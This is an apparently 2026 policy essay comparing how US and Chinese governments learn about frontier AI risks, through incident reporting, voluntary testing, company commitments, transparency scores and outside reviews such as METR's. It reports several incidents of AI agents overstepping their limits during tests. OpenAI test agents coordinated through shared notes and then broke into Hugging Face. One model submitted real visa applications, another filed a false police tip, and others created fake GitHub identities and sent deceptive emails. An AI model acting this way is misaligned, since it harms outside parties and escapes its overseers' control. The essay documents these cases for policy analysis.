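Chinese cybersecurity law is a test of whether compulsory reporting works better than trusting companies to report. Since September 2021, companies that supply software, hardware or network services have had to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. If a flaw is in someone else's component, they must also notify its maker immediately. They generally may not publish details before a fix is available.

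Less than three months later, a security researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that very many computer systems use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. On November 24, 2021, Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. It did not tell the ministry, which heard about the flaw from other security organisations on December 9. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The company said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

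The penalty was mild, but the government imposed it publicly on one of the country's biggest technology companies, so other companies could see that reporting a flaw only to the software's maker was no longer enough. The case also shows a limit of compulsory reporting. Despite having a rule, a deadline and a reporting system, the government learned of one of the worst software flaws in years about two weeks late, and from somebody else. It could punish Alibaba Cloud only because the flaw became public. If a company doesn't report a flaw and nobody else finds it, the ministry has no reason to investigate.

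A state can also use what it learns for other purposes. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares flaw reports with bodies that include the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Spies can exploit a flaw until engineers fix it. An official from the same centre is now a vice-chair of TC260's working group on AI safety. If China required AI developers to report dangerous capabilities in the same way, the regulator would learn when a new model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, but so would an intelligence service that could use the model for that purpose.

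## Records of what American developers tell the government

American developers need no federal licence to release a frontier model, so officials learn about unreleased models through a changing set of reporting rules, testing agreements and pledges. Most of these are voluntary. The main exceptions are a federal reporting order that lasted from 2023 to January 2025 and a California law that took effect in 2026.

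### The compulsory reports of 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the companies it thought were developing the most powerful models. That September it proposed a rule that would make the reports regular (Federal Register, 2024).

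Under the draft, a company would have notified the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including runs planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about how the company protected the training run and the model's weights from theft, who owned the weights, and what happened when testers tried to bring out dangerous behaviour. The company would have had 30 days to answer. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report them. Anyone who wilfully withholds information under the Defense Production Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

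The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would qualify, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. A developer that built an equally capable model with less computing power would have had nothing to report. The public would have learned almost nothing from the companies' reports, because the law forbids the bureau to publish them unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence.

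Still, under the draft rule officials would have learned about a model months before it existed, which does not happen under any of the later federal arrangements. The rule gave them no power to stop a training run, but they would have had time to question the company or look for another legal power. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still listed the rule as a proposal in November of that year. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the department never finalized the rule, two decisions in which Congress had no say.

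### Testing by agreement

The government also tests models, with the developers' consent. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and that the institute would suggest safety improvements in return. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar testing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

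These agreements let officials examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description. But no company has to sign one, and CAISI cannot delay a release or fine anyone. The 2024 announcement refers only to models that will reach the public, so it does not clearly cover a model a company keeps for its own use.

CAISI has had little protection from politics. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

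In a less visible arrangement, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A private company could not do this properly alone because it cannot check a model's answers against classified information it is not allowed to see. The agency and Anthropic used the work to develop software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers.

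### California's reporting law

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

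A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

California's SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

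The Hugging Face attack had also built up over time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that OpenAI's security researchers traced it to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another. The notes became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial attack methods and divided up work. An overseer would have wanted to know about this well before July. If California did not require a report of the break-in, it is very unlikely to have required one about the notes.

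OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities. But GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had attacked. None of these incidents became public through a compulsory report.

### Thirty days before release

The executive order of June 2, 2026, created a new, voluntary federal review. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners",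 whom the developers and officials choose together. The aim is for these partners to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before everyone else gets the model.

Developers face no penalty for refusing, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls the order a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it.

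The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking might never qualify for review, although CAISI could still test it by agreement. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. China's rules for reporting software flaws create the same conflict by passing the reports to an intelligence service.

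On August 4, 2026, the White House presented a framework for these reviews to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not publish the framework. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials reportedly asked to receive models as close to launch as possible. A test at that stage shows what customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem and comes after months of use inside the company. During a review, the developer's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model.

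### The dispute over the secret framework

On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative one. They argued that early access could let officials deny a model to everyone else, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own rules. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts.

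Smaller developers that publish their models' weights complained that they could not tell whether they were allowed to submit a model. Customers might come to prefer closed models they saw as government-approved, while the few companies that knew the rules could prepare for them. Leaving open-weight models out of the framework could also help small developers, since they would face no review, but the framework would then not cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

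The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Asia Society explains that publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American offensive and defensive cyber operations. A developer that knew the thresholds could also adjust a model to score just below them. The June order also commits the government to protecting companies' confidential information and intellectual property. Without that protection, few companies would volunteer an unreleased model.

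These reasons justify hiding the test questions and scores much more than the procedure. The government could publish which agencies take part, what happens after a bad result and how it chooses trusted partners, and none of this would help a hacker. China publishes the pass marks for its chatbot tests but keeps its officials' own questions secret.

A secret procedure also makes it harder to tell whether the system is really voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials could use the review to extract concessions and could widen its scope without public notice. Thierer called it a "de facto licensing regime". The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year gives companies some reason to think that refusing a voluntary request could hurt them.

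### The accord and the demand for incident reports

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It mainly covers how they supervise themselves. (*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on December 3.

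Under the accord, each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and set minimum standards for its internal controls. It is to announce a timetable for those controls by December 31 and aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by January 31, 2027. None of these steps requires the company to give the auditor's findings to the government or the public. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", which nobody has yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty.

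The government began demanding incident reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had applied for American visas. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

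The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, notes that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. The warning therefore carried no specific legal penalty. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

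Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic over Claude's restrictions, is designing the system for reporting breaches and other incidents. He is senior enough to get a quick response from the government, but a company may hesitate to send early, uncertain bad news to an official whose department buys its products and has already blacklisted one supplier. OpenAI also has its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, which it can change at any time. It published the framework in September, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

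### A late disclosure and an early one

Another incident that Anthropic disclosed in October occurred in July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged the impact of these incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

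No government oversight arrangement was designed to catch this. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, so a review of powerful new models would not have covered it. The tip injured nobody, so it fell below California's reporting threshold. Even a strict duty to report would have made little difference until Anthropic knew what its model had done. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has longer to report.

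In December, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government before they told the public. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on December 5, named no algorithms and withheld the methods. By then the government had studied the findings. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The Jerusalem Post reports that on December 3 the White House repeated an official assessment that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

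No federal rule forced the companies to do this, but they had good reasons. Their researchers knew what they had found, and security researchers commonly warn those who can fix a flaw before publishing it. An early announcement could have helped attackers break systems that the companies themselves use. The discovery also made their models look impressive, unlike the police tip, which made Anthropic look careless. The companies have not said when they first found the weaknesses, so the disclosure came before the public announcement but not necessarily soon after the discovery.

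Pride and embarrassment may explain part of the difference, but detection probably explains more, because developers cannot report events they have not noticed. A developer could shorten the delay by logging everything a model does on outside websites and having software or staff review the logs daily. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures came from faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. Congress could require such precautions as well as prompt reports.

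State ownership would not solve the detection problem by itself. According to Nolan, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests in July. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some of their safeguards. It disclosed the actions within about a month and is building real-time monitoring.

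### Who can test and who can act

Even a report that arrives promptly is of limited use if the people who understand it cannot act on it. Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for this split between those who can test models and those who can act on the results. CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can only make recommendations. The Office of the National Cyber Director helped draft the June order and has sought to lead on frontier AI, but its main work is defending networks. The NSA has technical skill and influence, though mostly in cyber operations.

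The Commerce Department includes both CAISI and the officials who enforce export controls, the legal power that the government used to restrict Fable 5 in June. Those officials could act against a model but do not specialize in testing one.

Developers disagree about how much power a government tester should have. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a proposal OpenAI published in June, which would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before release. CAISI could not block a model, however, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore offer little protection. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

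Legal power would not fully close the gap either. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop these methods with the companies it evaluates, which could make CAISI less independent. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors. The government would need enough testers to keep up with every release.

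### Comparison with China's filing

China's CAC has the power that CAISI lacks, but it appears to test for less dangerous things.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A few frontier developers; California's law also covers internal use | Generative AI services open to the public, from large and small companies; internal use is exempt |
| Timing | Federal review shortly before release; California incident reports usually within 15 days of discovery | Before public launch |
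| Technical depth | Tests of dangerous capabilities, some in classified settings | Documents and test accounts, with questions mainly about content |
| Compulsion | Federal testing is voluntary; California can seek penalties | The CAC can keep a service off the market |

The CAC had accepted 1,245 services by October 2026, while only five developers are known to have testing agreements with CAISI. American officials can therefore learn more about the most dangerous capabilities of a few models, as long as the developers cooperate. Chinese officials see far more products and do not depend on developers' goodwill, but their tests may miss the most dangerous capabilities. The American weakness stems largely from the law, which Congress could change without taking over any company. China could likewise give the CAC better testers without changing who owns the developers.

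Members of Congress had made three major proposals by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would put frontier AI under civilian-led federal oversight, according to Nolan. Its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, wants that oversight in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" rather than in the national security apparatus. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to matching the CAC's power, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

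The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, who might notice a problem such as the OpenAI agents' message board before it led to an attack. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a financial reason to monitor tests more closely. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

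## Scoring studies of company promises and public disclosure

Until Congress passes a law, American policy on frontier AI depends largely on company promises such as those in the September 2026 accord. The White House collected an earlier set of promises in 2023, and researchers have since looked for evidence that the companies kept them. Other researchers grade American, Chinese and European developers on their safety practices and on how much they publish. Nearly all of this work relies on public documents, so it measures transparency much more directly than safety.

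### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on them.

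| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders test models for serious dangers | 3 |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 4 |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights against theft | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
| Provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
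| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 |
| Societal risks | Support safety research, privacy, child protection and internal safety teams | 4 |
| Society's challenges | Apply AI to problems such as cancer, and educate workers and citizens | 3 |

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor what the companies did. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required them to publish anything.

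### How one promise becomes a score

The seventh commitment says that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", among other things. It doesn't define "empowering", so Wang and colleagues had to. They looked for a public document in which the company identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They accepted only information the company had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports.

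Two researchers separately scored each company 1 or 0, recording a source and a quotation. The whole team then discussed any disagreement. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their safety teams. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

OpenAI did not earn this point. It scored 25 out of 30, or 83 percent, and one more point would have raised its score to 87 percent.

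The 16 companies averaged 52 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each have 83 percent in the study's list of scores, while Apple came last with 13 percent. The companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero on that commitment, and none earned all three points.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 42.5 percent. (The individual scores in the paper give 71 percent for the first group, so these averages are approximate.) Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better, so the gap may not mean that early signers took their promises more seriously. Six of the seven early signers were also the only six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The seventh, Inflection,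 scored 37 percent, much like the later signers. The September group included companies such as Adobe and Palantir, whose main business is not building frontier models.

The study can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour either. That would require scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

### What the scores measure

A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Some companies have good reason not to publish, because a detailed description of their security would help a thief. Others had little to protect, because they mostly do not develop models or because, like Meta at the time, they let anyone download their main model. The average of 17 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how well companies guard their weights. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators,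 so the others could probably publish more without endangering themselves.

How much companies tell the government is just as hard to measure this way. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with officials, both for their public 2024 testing agreements. A company that briefed officials privately every month would not have earned it.

The method can also be too generous. The average for provenance was 92 percent, partly because a company that made no audio or image models automatically earned all four points. Those four points add 13 percentage points to a company's score, as much as Apple's entire score. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for helpful steps even when its other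 actions worked against them, so a company could score well by publishing a policy that it followed badly.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76 percent. Two people who each awarded half of the points at random would have agreed about 50 percent of the time. On average, the scorers initially disagreed about seven of each company's 30 points, so a difference of one or two points between companies means little. The difference between OpenAI's 25 and Inflection's 11 is too large to be explained by disagreement between the scorers.

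Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require each company to report its progress, for example after six months. The 2026 accord sets deadlines, but a company can meet them without publishing its auditor's findings.

Companies can also change their promises, which a single round of scoring will miss. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei has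 defended Anthropic's changes as necessary flexibility. Flexibility has some value when the technology changes this quickly, but overseers can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome.

### American, Chinese and European developers compared

The White House commitments covered no Chinese developers, so comparing countries requires other studies. One is an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The newest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey, and seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The table shows each company's overall score, out of 4.3, and its grades in two of those areas.

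| Company | Home | Overall score | Information sharing | Safety framework | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | B- | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 (C) | B- | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | D | D- | Yes |
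| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | D | D- | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | D- | F | No |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. The best and worst American companies are two points apart, so knowing that a developer is American helps fairly little in predicting its grade. Two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored higher than xAI.

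These grades are expert judgements. The panel had no fixed formula for weighing the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. On some indicators, companies also get credit for agreeing with the institute. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company can reasonably reject such a ban and still be open about its tests.

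*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower focus, measuring how much developers disclose about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it. In December 2025 the index scored 13 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The average fell to 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last, according to a summary of the index. American companies took both the highest and lowest places, and the two Chinese companies ranked between them.

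IBM's first place shows that a high transparency score is weak evidence of frontier safety. IBM does not build the most capable models, and disclosing where training data came from does little to show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Cooperation may also have affected the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including IBM, wrote their own transparency reports, while the researchers wrote them for the other six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic. A company knows where its own disclosures are and can add missing ones before the scoring.

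Both indices cover only two or three Chinese developers. Concordia AI looked at ten leading ones and found that only five had published safety results with at least one model release over a year. This is a lenient standard, since a company that released a dozen models and published results for one would meet it.

### The pledges by 17 Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. The commitments included testing models for dangers, creating safety teams and being more open about what the models can do. They resemble the 2023 US commitments and are similarly hard to enforce.

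Much less is known about whether the Chinese companies kept their promises. No study like Wang's seems to have scored the 17 signers on each promise. Concordia AI's count suggests that many Chinese developers have done little about openness, though the ten companies it covered are not the same group as the 17 signers. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behaviour, and that Z.ai had built some safety research into its products. But none of Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek had published a full safety framework, though Z.ai had also promised one to foreign governments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

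The companies may do safety work even though the documents are missing. When they file with the CAC, they submit security assessments that the public never sees. But those assessments mostly concern content, so they would not show whether a company had kept a promise to test for dangerous capabilities.

### Country, age, open weights and legal duty

Several explanations could account for the differences between developers. Nine companies are too few to distinguish reliably between these explanations, but some fit the grades better than others.

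The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023. Young companies have had less time to hire safety staff and write policies, and they are trying to catch up with established competitors. Age explains the other grades less well, because Anthropic, founded in 2021, came first, while Alibaba Cloud, which is more than a decade older, received a D-.

Companies that release open-weight models also tend to get low grades. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all let people download important models, and all four are in the bottom five. This is partly because one of the institute's indicators is whether a developer prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which a developer can hardly do once users have the weights. Outsiders can also test an open model without the developer's permission, as CAICT did with models from Alibaba,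 DeepSeek and Z.ai, but none of the institute's 37 indicators directly rewards that kind of openness.

Legal requirements may best explain what kinds of information companies publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, while Chinese law mainly requires companies to submit documents to the regulator. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba overall but received a slightly better grade than either for its framework. The law seems to have led xAI to publish that framework, though the company otherwise disclosed little.

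Legal requirements cannot explain why the leading companies lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks before California required them. Mistral also counts against this explanation, because it came last despite being based in the European Union, which has the most extensive AI law of the three regions. A better test would follow the same companies over time. If Chinese developers started publishing safety frameworks after Beijing required it, while their owners and the way they release models stayed the same, the legal requirement would be the likely cause.

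The panel also wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety, and it criticised them for leaving existential risks to the government. The two systems differ in this respect. A Chinese company that waits for instructions may do everything the state asks, but nobody will be working on a danger the state has not yet recognised.

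### What outside reviewers see

None of the scoring studies can show whether a company's published account matches its internal one. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has been able to compare the two at Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. It also disclosed that a gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. These voluntary disclosures suggest that the company cared about more than its image.

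METR could read some material that Anthropic left out of the public version of its Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

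An outsider who read only the public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. A transparency index would not have revealed the problem either, because its scorers award points for publishing a detailed report and cannot see the missing examples.

This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their text or vetoed its publication but did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments.

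METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for oversight because research that accelerates sharply could produce dangerous models before a regulator has time to react. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

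The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it concealed how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

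Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That explanation is believable, and it points to a drawback of market-led development, which is that companies have a commercial reason to hide evidence of how quickly AI is advancing. METR did have the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know that something important is missing.

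### How far private reviews can be trusted

Outside review has already caught mistakes. METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The reviewers also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Other evidence, including METR's own tests, led them to accept the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. They would probably have disagreed if they had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

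METR still depends heavily on the company it reviews. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and a staff interview that Anthropic provided. METR's researchers had ten business days to run their own tests on the model, and Anthropic could edit their summary before they approved the final text. METR was not paid under the agreement, which removes one conflict of interest.

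Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the remaining ties are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take away any powers it has.

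Anthropic has since addressed part of this criticism. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff now had nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The new terms make it harder for Anthropic to suppress an unfavourable conclusion, but they don't give METR the power to stop a model, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement. A law could fix both problems by making access compulsory and requiring reviewers to report to a regulator.

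Giving one trusted group more access also does little for everyone else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditors cannot simply verify a company's safety claims, because researchers have not settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If companies published their evidence, other experts could challenge the methods and develop better standards. However, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients.

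Some disclosure seems possible without such heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot study in early 2026 on the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control, but no Chinese developer did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

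A government-run project could admit reviewers on the same terms, and it would have less need to protect commercial secrets. It could still classify the evidence on national security grounds, or withdraw what it had already published, as the Pentagon's weapons-testing office did. It might also withhold evidence more readily than a company that needs the trust of customers and investors.

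## Observed cases of AI models being stopped or delayed

METR's reviewers can criticise Anthropic's models but cannot stop them. In 2026, both companies and governments stopped or delayed frontier models, which gives some direct evidence about the capacity to pause.

A developer can stop or delay a model by postponing its training, withholding the finished model from the public, withdrawing it after people have started using it, or keeping its own staff from using it, for instance to help build the next model. Each of these restricts only some of the developer's activities. A company that withholds a model can still use it for research, and a company that postpones a training run can still sell its existing models.

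| Case | What stopped | Who decided, and under what power | Evidence | Duration | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Use of released models | Commerce Department, under export controls | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | 18 days | Use of Anthropic's other models |
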